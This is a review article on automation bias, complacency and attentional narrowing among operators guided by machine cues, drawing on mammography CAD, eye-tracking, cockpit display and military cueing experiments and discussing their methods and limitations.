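# Automation bias and attentional narrowing when machine cues guide human decisions

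## What machine cues are and how people err with them

A machine cue is a signal from software that directs a person to a place, an object or a conclusion. Examples include arrows, boxes, alarms and risk scores on medical scans, cockpit displays and military targeting screens. The person who sees the cue and makes the decision is called the operator. Cues usually help operators search faster and judge more accurately, but they can also lead them to overlook things that aren't marked, check the machine too rarely, or accept a suggestion that other evidence contradicts. Aviation researchers began to study these errors around 1980, and researchers in medicine, public administration and defence have since adopted their terms.

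A radiologist may read a screening mammogram, a breast X-ray of a woman without symptoms, after computer-aided detection (CAD) software has searched the image and drawn a box around one small area. The box is a flag, a cue meaning that something is present or needs action. If the tissue inside the box is healthy, the flag is wrong. Outside the box there is silence, the absence of a flag from a system that should raise one when needed. Silence is also informative, because a radiologist who knows that the software searched the whole breast can treat an unflagged area as cleared by the software.

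*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 guide to reading mammograms, describes a real case in which a radiologist read a 44-year-old woman's mammogram as normal on a particularly busy day. CAD software then marked an asymmetry with tiny calcium deposits in the upper right breast, visible in only one of the X-ray projections.

### The four outcomes of a cue

For *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues assembled 60 mammograms that covered all four combinations of cancer present or absent and software flag or no flag.

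| Outcome | On the mammogram | Cases in the test by Taib and colleagues | Human error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | A mark on a cancer | 26 | None at the mark, though the reader may neglect the rest of the image |
| Wrong flag | A mark on healthy tissue | 14 | Commission error: acting on a wrong flag or recommendation |
| Correct silence | No mark, no cancer | 6 | None at the time, though a long run of them can discourage checking |
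| Wrong silence | A cancer without a mark | 14 | Omission error: missing a problem because the machine did not flag it |

The same counts yield the usual measures of a detection system. Prevalence, the share of cases with the disease, was 40 in 60. Sensitivity, the share of real targets detected, was 26 of 40 cancers, or 65%. Specificity, the share of target-free cases correctly cleared, was 6 of 20, or 30%. Reliability, the share of cases in which the cue is correct, was 32 in 60, or 53%. Taib and colleagues deliberately filled the set with the software's failures, so these figures describe the test and reveal little about the product's general performance. In ordinary screening, cancer is rare and the software correctly marks nothing in most cases.

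Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the 60 cases without the software and again with it six weeks later. On the cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. On healthy cases that the software had wrongly flagged, their specificity rose instead, from 21% to 39%.

That rise is odd, and it complicates the first result. One possible explanation is that the readers changed their decision criterion, which is how much evidence a person requires before saying that a target is present. Readers who were stricter in the second round would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern that Taib and colleagues found. Since everyone read without the software first, the design cannot separate the effect of the cues from the effect of a second reading. Each mark also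 had a score, and the display showed any region that scored 10 or more out of 100. A score as low as 12 may reassure a reader as much as it alarms one.

An earlier experiment found that wrong advice did more harm than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had people diagnose problems in a simulated process-control system. After several trials of perfect advice, the aid failed without warning, giving one group wrong advice and another none. Missing advice slowed people down and reduced their accuracy, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. The two experiments probably differ because missing advice was easier to notice in this one. The aid normally supplied a diagnosis, so people could see when it was absent, but when an aid marks nothing on a mammogram, readers can't tell from that whether it has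 missed something.

### Looking, checking and deciding

An omission error in the radiologist's report does not show what caused it. Suppose the software's box sits high in the breast and an unmarked cancer lies lower down. The radiologist may never have looked there, may have glanced at the spot but not inspected it closely, or may have inspected it, found it suspicious, and cleared it because the software had not flagged it. These lapses have different names, but many papers do not distinguish between them.

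Attentional narrowing, which many papers call attentional or cognitive tunnelling, is a reduction in what an operator examines or notices outside the cued place. Researchers usually detect it through what people neglect. The common measures are missed rare events and worse performance on other tasks, according to the doctoral dissertation *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* (2025). Eye tracking shows it more directly. For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues recorded the gaze of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With cues on the screen, the share of the breast their gaze covered fell from 11.1% to 9.5%, and the time they spent on the lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds.

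The readers' accuracy still improved. Their area under the curve, which measures how well they separate cancers from healthy cases, rose from 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Narrowing therefore describes where attention goes, and whether it does harm depends on what lies outside the marked areas.

An operator is complacent when they check an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Some reduction in checking is reasonable, because automation is meant to save that effort. For example, a radiologist can reasonably look less closely at regions the software leaves unmarked if it misses one cancer in a thousand, but would be complacent to do so if it misses one in three.

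Automation bias is a decision error in which a person follows a machine's output, or its silence, without giving due weight to other available evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defines it similarly, as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. The radiologist who clears a spot she found suspicious shows automation bias if her own evidence deserved more weight than the machine's silence.

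Published papers use these terms more loosely. Wickens and colleagues use "automation bias" for errors that follow wrong advice and "complacency" for errors that follow missing advice, so the label depends on how the machine failed. This makes experiments easy to classify, but it leaves no term for the error of an operator who sees evidence of a problem and dismisses it because the machine gave no alert.

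In a 2021 presentation to the US National Academies, Christopher Wickens distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is a behaviour, and noted that the correlation between them is often low. Asking operators how much they trust a system is therefore a poor guide to whether they will check it. Wickens also described how people can trust a machine too little and ignore it or switch it off, which engineers call the "cry wolf" effect.

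### From the cockpit to a joint model

Researchers first described tunnelling in studies of head-up displays, which project flight data onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight, and helmet displays, which do the same in front of the eye. These displays spare pilots the glance down to the instruments, but they can also hold attention on the symbols while something happens in the scene behind them. In some studies, pilots missed an obstacle on the runway. *Object-Based Attention and Cognitive Tunneling* (Jarmasz, Herdman and Johannsdottir, 2005) discusses one explanation, which is that the visual system groups the symbols into a single object and attends to it separately from the scene. By then, researchers had applied the idea well beyond such displays. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) reviewed evidence that compelling three-dimensional displays, dealing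 with faults and complacency about automation could all produce tunnelling.

The other terms came out of 1990s research on cockpit automation, in which experimenters tested how well people monitored automated systems and whether they acted on false alerts. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the phrase "automation bias" in the mid-1990s. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how researchers later documented the same tendency in doctors advised by software.

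For years most researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they share an underlying weakness of attention. Their model starts from a person's readiness to monitor a particular system lightly, which they call complacency potential. High and steady reliability increases it, and so does a favourable attitude to automation. Whether this readiness affects behaviour depends largely on workload, because an operator with several tasks takes attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling. The operator may fail to check the raw data, or may look at the data without taking them in.

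The machine is usually right, so relying on it usually does no harm, and each uneventful outcome strengthens the habit. Noticing a failure weakens it again. If the operator misses the failure, the result is an omission error when the machine gave no alert and a commission error when it gave a wrong one.

This loop helps explain why experience protects people less than expected. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. People who practice with a machine that is nearly always right mostly see more uneventful outcomes. The model's weakness is that it uses the word "attention" too broadly. An operator who looks straight at contradictory data and still follows the machine may have failed to process the data, or may have understood them and judged the machine to be the better source.

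Romeo and Conti's (2025) systematic review in *AI & Society*, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, covers 35 peer-reviewed experiments from 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 people. Horowitz and Kahn's study of aircraft identification supplied 9,000 of the participants. In that study, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, people with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable came closest to the right balance. Another experiment suggested that people carry trust over from one AI system to the next, which they seldom do with human colleagues. Professional expertise gave the most consistent protection against automation bias, though experts still followed wrong advice.

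Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model tied complacency to competition between tasks, but Romeo and Conti's review cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks as well, and linked it to how hard the machine's output is to verify. This difficulty fits the case of a radiologist reading a single image better than multitasking does. An experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe is consistent with this explanation. Its 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested annotations and were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra effort.

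Three studies in the review pose a stronger challenge because they found no automation bias at all. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants used an algorithm's score to help decide whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more willing to act on a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan-sounding name than on a similar score for a teacher with a Dutch name. Selten and colleagues likewise found that police officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgement. These findings suggest that people use machines to confirm what they already think.

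Romeo and Conti reply that confirmation cannot account for an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which radiologists rated advice from an AI as poorer but still relied on it. Confirmation alone also has trouble explaining the mammogram results of Taib and colleagues, since the readers abandoned findings they had made six weeks earlier. Confirmation probably matters most where operators already have a firm opinion, as people do about teachers and suspects. The machine has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as with a faint shadow on an X-ray.

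The review cannot show whether attention or judgement contributes more to these errors. Romeo and Conti treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, and the studies they reviewed most often measured agreement with incorrect advice, which captures people's decisions but not what they looked at or checked. Romeo and Conti also acknowledge that their search terms missed several relevant studies, and they added papers from reference lists and their own files.

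### Cues to a place and cues to a conclusion

A plain box shows the radiologist where to look and leaves her to judge what is there, which gives her a chance to reject it. A wrong box still takes up time and may keep her looking at the wrong place when there is a tumour elsewhere. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested such boxes on chest X-rays in a small pilot with three radiologists, reported in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*.

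Other cues give the operator a conclusion, such as a diagnosis printed above a heart trace or the word "hostile" beside a radar contact. The operator can accept it without finding the evidence. Many products combine both kinds of cue. *An additional set of eyes*, a Healthcare in Europe article about the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, describes a display that marks the locations of calcifications with diamonds and those of soft-tissue lesions with circles, each with a coloured number for the degree of suspicion.

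A cue that suggests a conclusion can mislead people even when they can see the whole image. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested BI-RADS category, a grade on the standard scale for mammogram findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product, so the experiment measured how far radiologists defer to advice they believe comes from a machine.

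## How a cue guides the eyes

A cue that points to a place affects what people notice before they have judged anything. Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980) measured this effect in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, using a display much simpler than a mammogram. They asked 12 volunteers to look at the centre of a screen and press a key as soon as a letter appeared to the left or right. About a second before the letter, a symbol appeared at the centre. It was either an arrow, which pointed to the correct side in 80% of cases and the wrong side in the rest, or a plus sign, which meant that both sides were equally likely. Psychologists call the correct arrows valid cues and the wrong ones invalid cues.

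The volunteers took 249 milliseconds on average to respond after a valid arrow, 266 after a plus sign and 297 after an invalid arrow. Compared with the plus sign, an invalid arrow therefore slowed responses by 31 milliseconds, nearly twice the 17 that a valid one saved. The arrows were right four times in five, so they still saved about 7 milliseconds on average.

People can shift attention in this way without moving their eyes. Posner monitored eye position in an earlier version of the task and found movements of more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials. An eye tracker therefore gives an incomplete record of attention.

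Posner and colleagues found evidence that the arrow did more than make people readier to press the key. Telling people which letter to expect did not speed them up, though it should have if the arrow had only increased general readiness. People choosing between two keys also responded faster at the expected place without making more errors. In a pilot version with a single key, which people were to press for digits but not letters, they often pressed it for letters at the expected place. Adding a second key for letters removed the extra errors but kept the gain in speed.

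The volunteers also had trouble preparing for two places at once. When Posner and colleagues told them the most likely and second most likely positions, they benefited clearly at the second only if it was next to the first. If the same limit holds for medical images, a radiologist facing several scattered marks has to examine them one at a time.

### Cues that capture attention and cues that need interpreting

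A flash at a target's location can direct people without interpretation, but they have to interpret an arrow at the centre of a screen first. Muller and Rabbitt (1989), in *Reflexive and Voluntary Orienting of Visual Attention*, compared the two by briefly brightening one of four boxes or showing a central arrow that pointed to one. They built on a 1981 experiment in which Jonides told people to ignore the cues and found that they could ignore only the arrows. Muller and Rabbitt found that an irrelevant flash also disrupted attention that people were voluntarily directing in response to an arrow.

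Attention captured by a flash peaks after about 120 milliseconds and soon fades, according to *Covert spatial attention is uniform across cardinal meridians despite differential adaptation* (2026). Voluntary attention takes about 300 milliseconds to deploy and can last for many seconds. Its effects grow with the share of cues that are valid, but the effects of captured attention do not.

Arrows blur this distinction. The 2023 review *Attention to space and time* describes them as so familiar that they shift attention even when they point the wrong way half the time. Researchers still disagree about whether flashes and arrows engage one attention mechanism or two, according to *Visual attention*, a 2026 review.

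A box that pops up on a scan combines both kinds of cue, since its sudden appearance draws the eye and the radiologist also knows what it means. Even if she decides not to trust the software because it is often wrong, she may be unable to avoid glancing at the box. But that first glance lasts a fraction of a second, and a mammogram takes about half a minute to read, so the glance alone is unlikely to explain a missed cancer. Where she chooses to look afterwards probably matters more.

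Those later choices depend partly on whether the marks have proved useful. Highlighting validity is the share of cases in which a highlighted item is the target. Fisher and Tan found in 1989 that the benefit of highlighting depended on its validity, its type and how likely people were to look at highlighted items first. Highlighting that did not predict the target had no effect on search.

Johnson, Liao and Tse (2003), in *The Effect of Symbology Location and Format on Attentional Deployment*, found the same in a study for NASA of eight students using a cockpit traffic display. The students searched nine aircraft symbols for the one on a collision course in one task and the one at an even-numbered flight level in another. About half the symbols were bright, and the target was bright on half the trials. Students found bright targets no faster than dim ones, so they apparently did not search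 the bright symbols first. They did have their own search habits, finding targets fastest near the centre in both tasks and, away from the centre, faster on the left in the altitude task.

This is weak evidence about a single box on a scan, because four or five bright symbols out of nine do not stand out the way one box does. Johnson and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which one item in a unique colour slowed people down even though they were trying to ignore it.

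### Guided search

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe has spent more than thirty years developing a model that combines these influences. *Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) describes the current version, in which people see something everywhere in a scene at once but can recognise only a few items at a time. The visual system therefore ranks locations on a "priority map", and attention goes to the highest-ranked location about 20 times a second. Recognising an item takes more than 150 milliseconds, so the brain works on several items at once, each at a different stage. The eyes settle on only three or four places a second.

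Five things influence the map: how much an item differs from its surroundings in basic features such as colour (its salience), the searcher's idea of what the target looks like, what the person has recently attended to, which features have brought rewards, and the structure and meaning of the scene. For example, someone looking for people in a street looks along the pavement and ignores the sky, and a radiologist knows where tumours tend to be. Brain recordings in *Guided visual search is associated with target boosting and distractor suppression* (2025) fit this account. When people knew the target's colour, early visual areas responded more strongly to that colour and less to the other one, starting after about 200 milliseconds.

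A machine cue can raise a location's priority in several of these ways. A coloured box is salient, and if earlier boxes have been correct, the radiologist has a reason to look there first. Because attention is limited, raising the box's priority lowers the relative priority of everything else, including places she would otherwise have checked based on her training.

The model also covers when people stop looking. If no target turns up, a quitting signal builds until it reaches a threshold and the search ends. Feedback from earlier searches raises or lowers the threshold. If software has nearly always marked everything important, its operator would probably give up sooner on the unmarked areas, although Wolfe's simulations concern ordinary search without software.

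### How much time a perfect cue saves

When targets closely resemble the other objects, guidance is weak and people have to inspect objects more or less one by one. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a standard model for this case, called serial self-terminating search:

unaided search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of objects that are not the target, and T is the time needed to inspect one and reject it. The constant a covers confirming that a candidate really is the target and making the response. The division by two is there because people find the target, on average, after inspecting half the objects. A cue that always points to the target leaves only one object to inspect:

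search time with a perfect location cue = a + T

*Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment by the Colorado State University group. Participants sat in a room with 32 small models built from coloured toy blocks and wore a headset that overlaid images on the real scene. They had to find one particular model, either unaided or with one of three cues. The analysis covered 24 people.

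From this experiment, Warden and colleagues calculated that a was 4.6 seconds and T was 0.29 seconds. With n = 32, the model gives 4.6 + (32 × 0.29)/2, or 9.24 seconds, for unaided search and 4.6 + 0.29, or 4.89 seconds, for search with a perfect cue. The measured times were 10.2 seconds without a cue and 4.87 seconds with an arrow that always pointed to the target.

| Cue | Expected search time | Measured mean |
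|---|---|---|
| None | a + nT/2 | 10.2 s |
| Arrow pointing to the target in the room | a + T | 4.87 s |
| Small map with the target highlighted | a + T, plus time to relate the map to the room | 6.67 s |
| Picture of the target | a′ + (n − x)T/2 | 9.21 s |

The model accounts for 4.35 of the 5.33 seconds that the arrow saved. Its near-perfect match for the arrow does not confirm the model, because a and T came from the same data. The later paper puts T at about 0.33 seconds for this experiment. With an a of about 4.7, that value would reproduce the rounded times of 10 and 5 seconds exactly.

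The equations are more useful for showing which parts of the task take the most time. A cue saves (n/2 − 1)T, which grows with the number of objects and would be about 14 seconds for 100 objects. The cue does not reduce the constant a, which makes up 94% of the predicted time with a cue. Once an arrow has removed the search, people can go much faster only by spending less time confirming what they have found.

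This experiment could not show whether people skipped that step, because the arrow was always right and anyone who followed it blindly would have chosen correctly. Errors fell from 18.8% without a cue to 7.3% with the arrow. Warden and colleagues suspected that some participants had followed the arrow or the map without checking.

The picture cue worked differently because it showed what the target looked like but not where it was. In the table, x stands for the objects a person can rule out at a glance, such as those of the wrong colour, and a′ is the time needed to compare a candidate with the picture. The picture saved only about a second. In a later experiment with 48 objects, whose instructions stressed checking, people with the picture were slower but more accurate than people with no cue. Warden and colleagues suggest that a picture that stays in view encourages people to compare carefully,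 whereas people following an arrow must rely on their memory of the target.

### What happens to radiologists' gaze

The serial model fits mammograms imperfectly because they have no countable set of objects to inspect. Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of how cues change visual search. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate with AI marks, and their gaze covered less of the breast but stayed longer on the lesions.

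Unlike Warden's arrow, the marks did not speed up the search. Radiologists took 30.8 seconds per examination with AI and 29.4 without it, and their eyes first reached the lesion after 3.8 seconds with AI and 3.4 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. One likely reason is the timing of the marks. *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, compares coverage before and after readers activated the marks, which suggests that they often began looking without them.

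Gommers and colleagues call the change in gaze "a more efficient search" in the study's abstract, but in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), they write that radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively". Both descriptions can be accurate. A radiologist who looks longer at a marked lesion and less at the surrounding tissue loses nothing if the software marked every cancer, but she misses any unmarked cancer in the part she skipped. A map of her gaze looks identical in both cases, so researchers also need to know where the cancers were and which of them the software marked.

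AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* gives an example in which narrower coverage did no harm. On the mammogram of a 72-year-old woman without cancer, one radiologist's coverage was 12.3% without AI and 9.2% with it. The software had rated the examination low risk, and the radiologist correctly chose not to recall her either time. Gommers told RSNA that low scores probably reassured readers and helped them move faster through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. She also warned that relying too heavily on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers.

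The overall results cannot show how often the harmful version occurred. The 12 radiologists each read 75 examinations with cancer, for a total of 900 readings. They missed the cancer in 165 of these without AI and in 115 with it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). The net gain of 50 could be 50 extra detections and no losses, or 70 extra detections and 20 missed cancers that radiologists would have found unaided.

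Gommers and colleagues counted tissue as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a point where the eyes rested. By that measure, radiologists left almost 90% of the breast uncovered even without AI, yet they still found most of the cancers. They presumably used peripheral vision to rule out much of the tissue, as Wolfe's model would predict. The fall in coverage from 11.1% to 9.5% therefore does not mean that 1.6% of the breast went unseen. Resting the eyes on a spot also does not guarantee a proper inspection. Taib and colleagues found that fixations, the pauses between eye movements, were slightly shorter on cases with a wrong flag than on the same cases without AI.

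In the chest X-ray pilot by Matsumoto and colleagues, by contrast, radiologists looked at more of the lungs when they had a cue. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules and again without boxes at least two weeks later. Where the box was correct, they reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer than without it. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lesion fast and verifying it thoroughly.

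The order of the sessions weakens that interpretation. The boxes always came first, so the radiologists may have read faster and looked around less in the second session because they had seen the images before. Familiarity does not explain why they reached the lesions sooner in the first session, which makes that result more convincing. The two studies also measured coverage differently. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze path crossed, so a longer path tends to raise coverage even when the eyes do not stop. The gaze analysis included only correct boxes, so it does not show where the radiologists looked when a box was wrong or missing.

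The three readers also differed widely. One typically spent about 5 seconds on an X-ray with a correct box and looked at 53% of the lungs, while the other two spent 13 to 15 seconds and looked at 74% and 86%. On the 12 healthy X-rays with a wrong box, this reader gave the right answer twice, compared with seven times when the same images had no box. The others were right 10 and 11 times with the wrong boxes. The reader who looked least also agreed most with the software, but with three readers this could easily be a coincidence.

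### Novices and experts

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as an unsettled question whether artificial aids will, over time, impair people's normal search by giving them the answer directly. A University of Zurich study, *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, offers some early evidence. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues tracked the eyes of six radiology residents and six expert chest radiologists as they read 50 X-rays before using AI, with AI marks and confidence scores, and after the AI was removed.

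To measure how systematic each person's viewing was, the researchers divided the X-ray into a grid of 49 squares and recorded the order in which the eyes visited them. They then compared these sequences using Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. For example, turning A-B-C-D into A-C-D takes one deletion. They adjusted the counts for sequence length. The more a radiologist's route varies from one X-ray to the next, the higher the score.

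The novices' viewing became markedly less systematic with AI and stayed that way after the researchers removed it, while the experts' viewing did not change significantly. Belde and colleagues conclude that AI may interfere with search habits that trainees are still forming, whereas experts fit it into an established routine.

The experts' result is consistent with Wolfe's model, in which long experience of similar scenes helps steer attention and could counteract a mark's effect on it. But the study had only six experts, so it could have missed a modest change. The lasting effect on novices is harder to interpret because the three conditions came in a fixed order and no comparison group read the X-rays three times without AI. Tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could also have made the novices' search less regular. A less regular search is not necessarily worse, because a reader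 who goes straight to a suspicious shadow has a good reason to depart from routine.

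## Missing an unmarked object when something else is marked

To test whether marking one object makes people miss another, experimenters hide an unmarked object in a scene and compare how often people find it when something else is marked and when nothing is. They need this comparison because eye tracking alone can't show whether the mark causes people to miss the object.

### A nuclear device in the hills

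Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this for the US Army. They seated 16 people, half of them military, in a small room with hilly terrain projected on three walls. Participants wore glasses that imitated a helmet display by laying green symbols over the terrain. As scouts, they searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. One trial in ten also included a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants to give the device priority over everything else, and drew it with more contrast than the other targets.

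An arrow pointed towards each tank and changed into a frame once the tank came into view. The arrows were never wrong. Soldiers and the device had no arrow. Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers, but they found the device in 72% of trials when it appeared with an uncued soldier and in 53% when it appeared with a cued tank. Cueing a routine target therefore seemed to reduce detection of the most important object in the scene by 19 percentage points.

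However, tanks and soldiers differ in more than the arrow. A tank might draw more attention away from a nearby object than a soldier does, even without an arrow. The land mines could have avoided this problem, because half of them had arrows and half did not. Yeh and colleagues used the mines to show that arrows made search much faster, but they never put the device in a scene with a mine.

A more serious flaw is that participants reported only one object per trial, and the display went dark once they had done so. The arrow made the tank quicker to find. Someone who quickly finds and reports a tank has had less time to come across the device than someone still looking for a soldier.

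The response times fit this account. On both kinds of trial, people who found the device did so faster than people typically found the tank or soldier. They also found it faster on tank trials than on soldier trials. A race would produce both results, because the device counted as found only when people spotted it before the other target, and they had to spot it sooner when that target was a cued tank.

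The race between the tank and the device doesn't rule out an effect of the cue. Participants had orders to put the device first, so a careful scout would have looked around before reporting the tank. The arrow also turned them towards the part of the terrain where the device was, which should have helped them find it. The cue may well have led them to finish before they had looked for the device. But finishing too early is a different failure from overlooking an unmarked object, and this experiment can't separate the two.

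In two experiments published in 1999, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull again found that people missed more unmarked objects when something else was marked, though the effect was smaller when the cue appeared on a hand-held display. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens reported an experiment in which 16 military personnel flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were correct either always or 75% of the time. Yeh's doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that people found more of the unexpected targets near a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable.

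This result suggests that trust in the cue contributes to the narrowing, because a flash captures attention no matter how often it is right. But if these trials also ended with the first report, another explanation is that people who doubt an arrow take longer to examine what it points to, and so have more time to notice something else.

### Marked and unmarked letters

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) avoided the mismatch between tanks and soldiers in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* Their observers looked for the same target, a letter T among Ls on a noisy background, whether or not the software had marked it. Without CAD, observers found 81% of the targets. With CAD, they found 97% of the marked targets and 56% of the unmarked ones. The marks therefore lowered detection of unmarked targets by 25 percentage points. Whether CAD helps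 overall depends on how many targets the software marks.

Search took as long with CAD as without it, so the observers with marks must have used the same time differently rather than simply rushing, as Yeh's scouts may have done.

In a second experiment, Drew and colleagues made the targets easy to see but hard to identify, and marking something else no longer made people more likely to miss an unmarked target. If people can see every candidate at a glance, a mark on one of them apparently does not stop them from considering the others. The same software could therefore cause a radiologist to miss a faint cancerous mass hidden in dense tissue, as in the first experiment, but have no effect on her reading of an obvious lump of uncertain nature, as in the second.

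The eye-tracking results were less clear. Observers with CAD covered less of the display, but the difference was small, and its size depended on how large an area around the point of gaze Drew and colleagues assumed a person can take in. Coverage also fell in the second experiment, where CAD did not make observers miss more unmarked targets. A drop in coverage alone is therefore poor evidence that people are missing targets.

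In a more recent study with similar displays, *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) tracked the eyes of 20 people searching for a T among Ls. The results suggest that the cues affected which items people attended to but did not improve how well they processed those items. If that also holds for CAD, people miss an unmarked target mainly because they never attend to it.

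### Cancers outside the box

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) pasted pictures of masses into real, healthy mammograms and drew a red box on some of them to imitate CAD. Each experiment had 24 volunteers, whom the researchers briefly taught to recognise the masses.

Kunar and colleagues also varied prevalence, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by having people search for tools among overlapping objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and up to 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people tend to give up sooner on images without a target and to adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one. Telling them to slow down does not remove the effect. The effect matters for breast screening because fewer than 1% of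 the women screened in the UK have breast cancer.

In the simpler version of the task, volunteers looked for one particular cancer. In the harder version, they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. The table gives the percentage of cancers they missed. Different volunteers did the task without software, so comparisons with the no-software column are less reliable than comparisons among the other three.

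| Task | No software in use | Box on the cancer | Box elsewhere | Software in use but no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, in 50% of images | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| One known cancer, in 2% of images | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Eight possible masses, in 50% of images | 8.5% | 2.1% | 24.8% | 13.5% |
| Eight possible masses, in 4% of images | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

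When volunteers looked for one rare cancer, they missed it less often with a box in the wrong place than with no box. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a mark draws attention away from everything else. The likely reason is that a box anywhere suggested the image contained a cancer, since boxes appeared on 80% of the images with a cancer and only 24% of the healthy ones. Volunteers took about 0.75 seconds to clear a healthy image with a box and 0.67 seconds to clear one without, so the absence of a box seems to have reassured them.

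When people had to look for any of eight possible masses, the order reversed, and they missed more masses when a box marked something else than when there was no box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people can't keep so many targets clearly in mind, so they rely on the box instead of comparing each patch of tissue with all eight from memory.

The figures for the harder task probably understate that harm. Volunteers pressed a key to say that a mass was present and did not have to point to it. Someone who overlooked the cancer but mistook the boxed tissue for a mass would have scored a correct answer. Such mistakes were common, as volunteers reported a mass in 47% of the healthy images that had a box when masses were rare. A standard correction for guessing assumes that people who overlook a cancer say "present" as often as they do on a healthy image of the same kind:

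share of cancers overlooked = share missed / (1 − false alarm rate)

With a box elsewhere, the corrected miss rate is 24.4 / (1 − 0.47), or about 46%. It is 24% for images without a box and 23% for volunteers who had no software. On this estimate, a misplaced box roughly doubled the share of rare cancers that people missed. The correction is rough because it uses group averages, and volunteers differed greatly in how often they raised false alarms. When Kunar and colleagues repeated the 50% condition with new volunteers, who raised far fewer false alarms, the corrected rates were only 20% with a box elsewhere and 16% without a box.

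Volunteers who reported a mass then had to say whether it was cancerous or benign. They identified 60% of the cancers outside a box, compared with 74% when there was no box. Guessing may account for part of this gap too, since someone who has seen only the boxed tissue can't identify a cancer elsewhere. But it is unlikely to explain the repeat experiment, where false alarms were much rarer and identification still fell from 81% to 72%. Some volunteers apparently saw the cancer and judged it benign because the software had not marked it, which is an error of judgement rather than attention. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a later paper from the same laboratory, notes that the effect has appeared in some of its experiments but not in others.

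Volunteers with an hour's experience with mammograms may be easier to mislead than radiologists, but limited clinical evidence suggests that radiologists are vulnerable too. Kunar and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses in areas without a cue, although few radiologists took part and 45 of the 110 images contained a mass. Taib and colleagues' test with experienced NHS readers also suggests this vulnerability, although the readers had seen every case before.

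### Vehicles on the runway

Aviation researchers had reported a similar problem earlier. In 1980, Fischer, Haines and Price found that pilots in a simulator were more likely to miss a runway incursion (a vehicle or aircraft in the way) when they flew with a head-up display, though the study did not test the difference statistically. A pooled analysis by Fadden, Wickens and Ververs in 2000 also found that head-up displays made pilots worse at detecting very rare events, even though the displays helped with most tasks, such as holding the flight path.

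Unlike CAD marks, these displays do not usually point to a target in the scene. The studies therefore show that symbols in the line of sight can compete for attention with the scene behind them, but they do not show what happens when software marks one object and leaves another unmarked.

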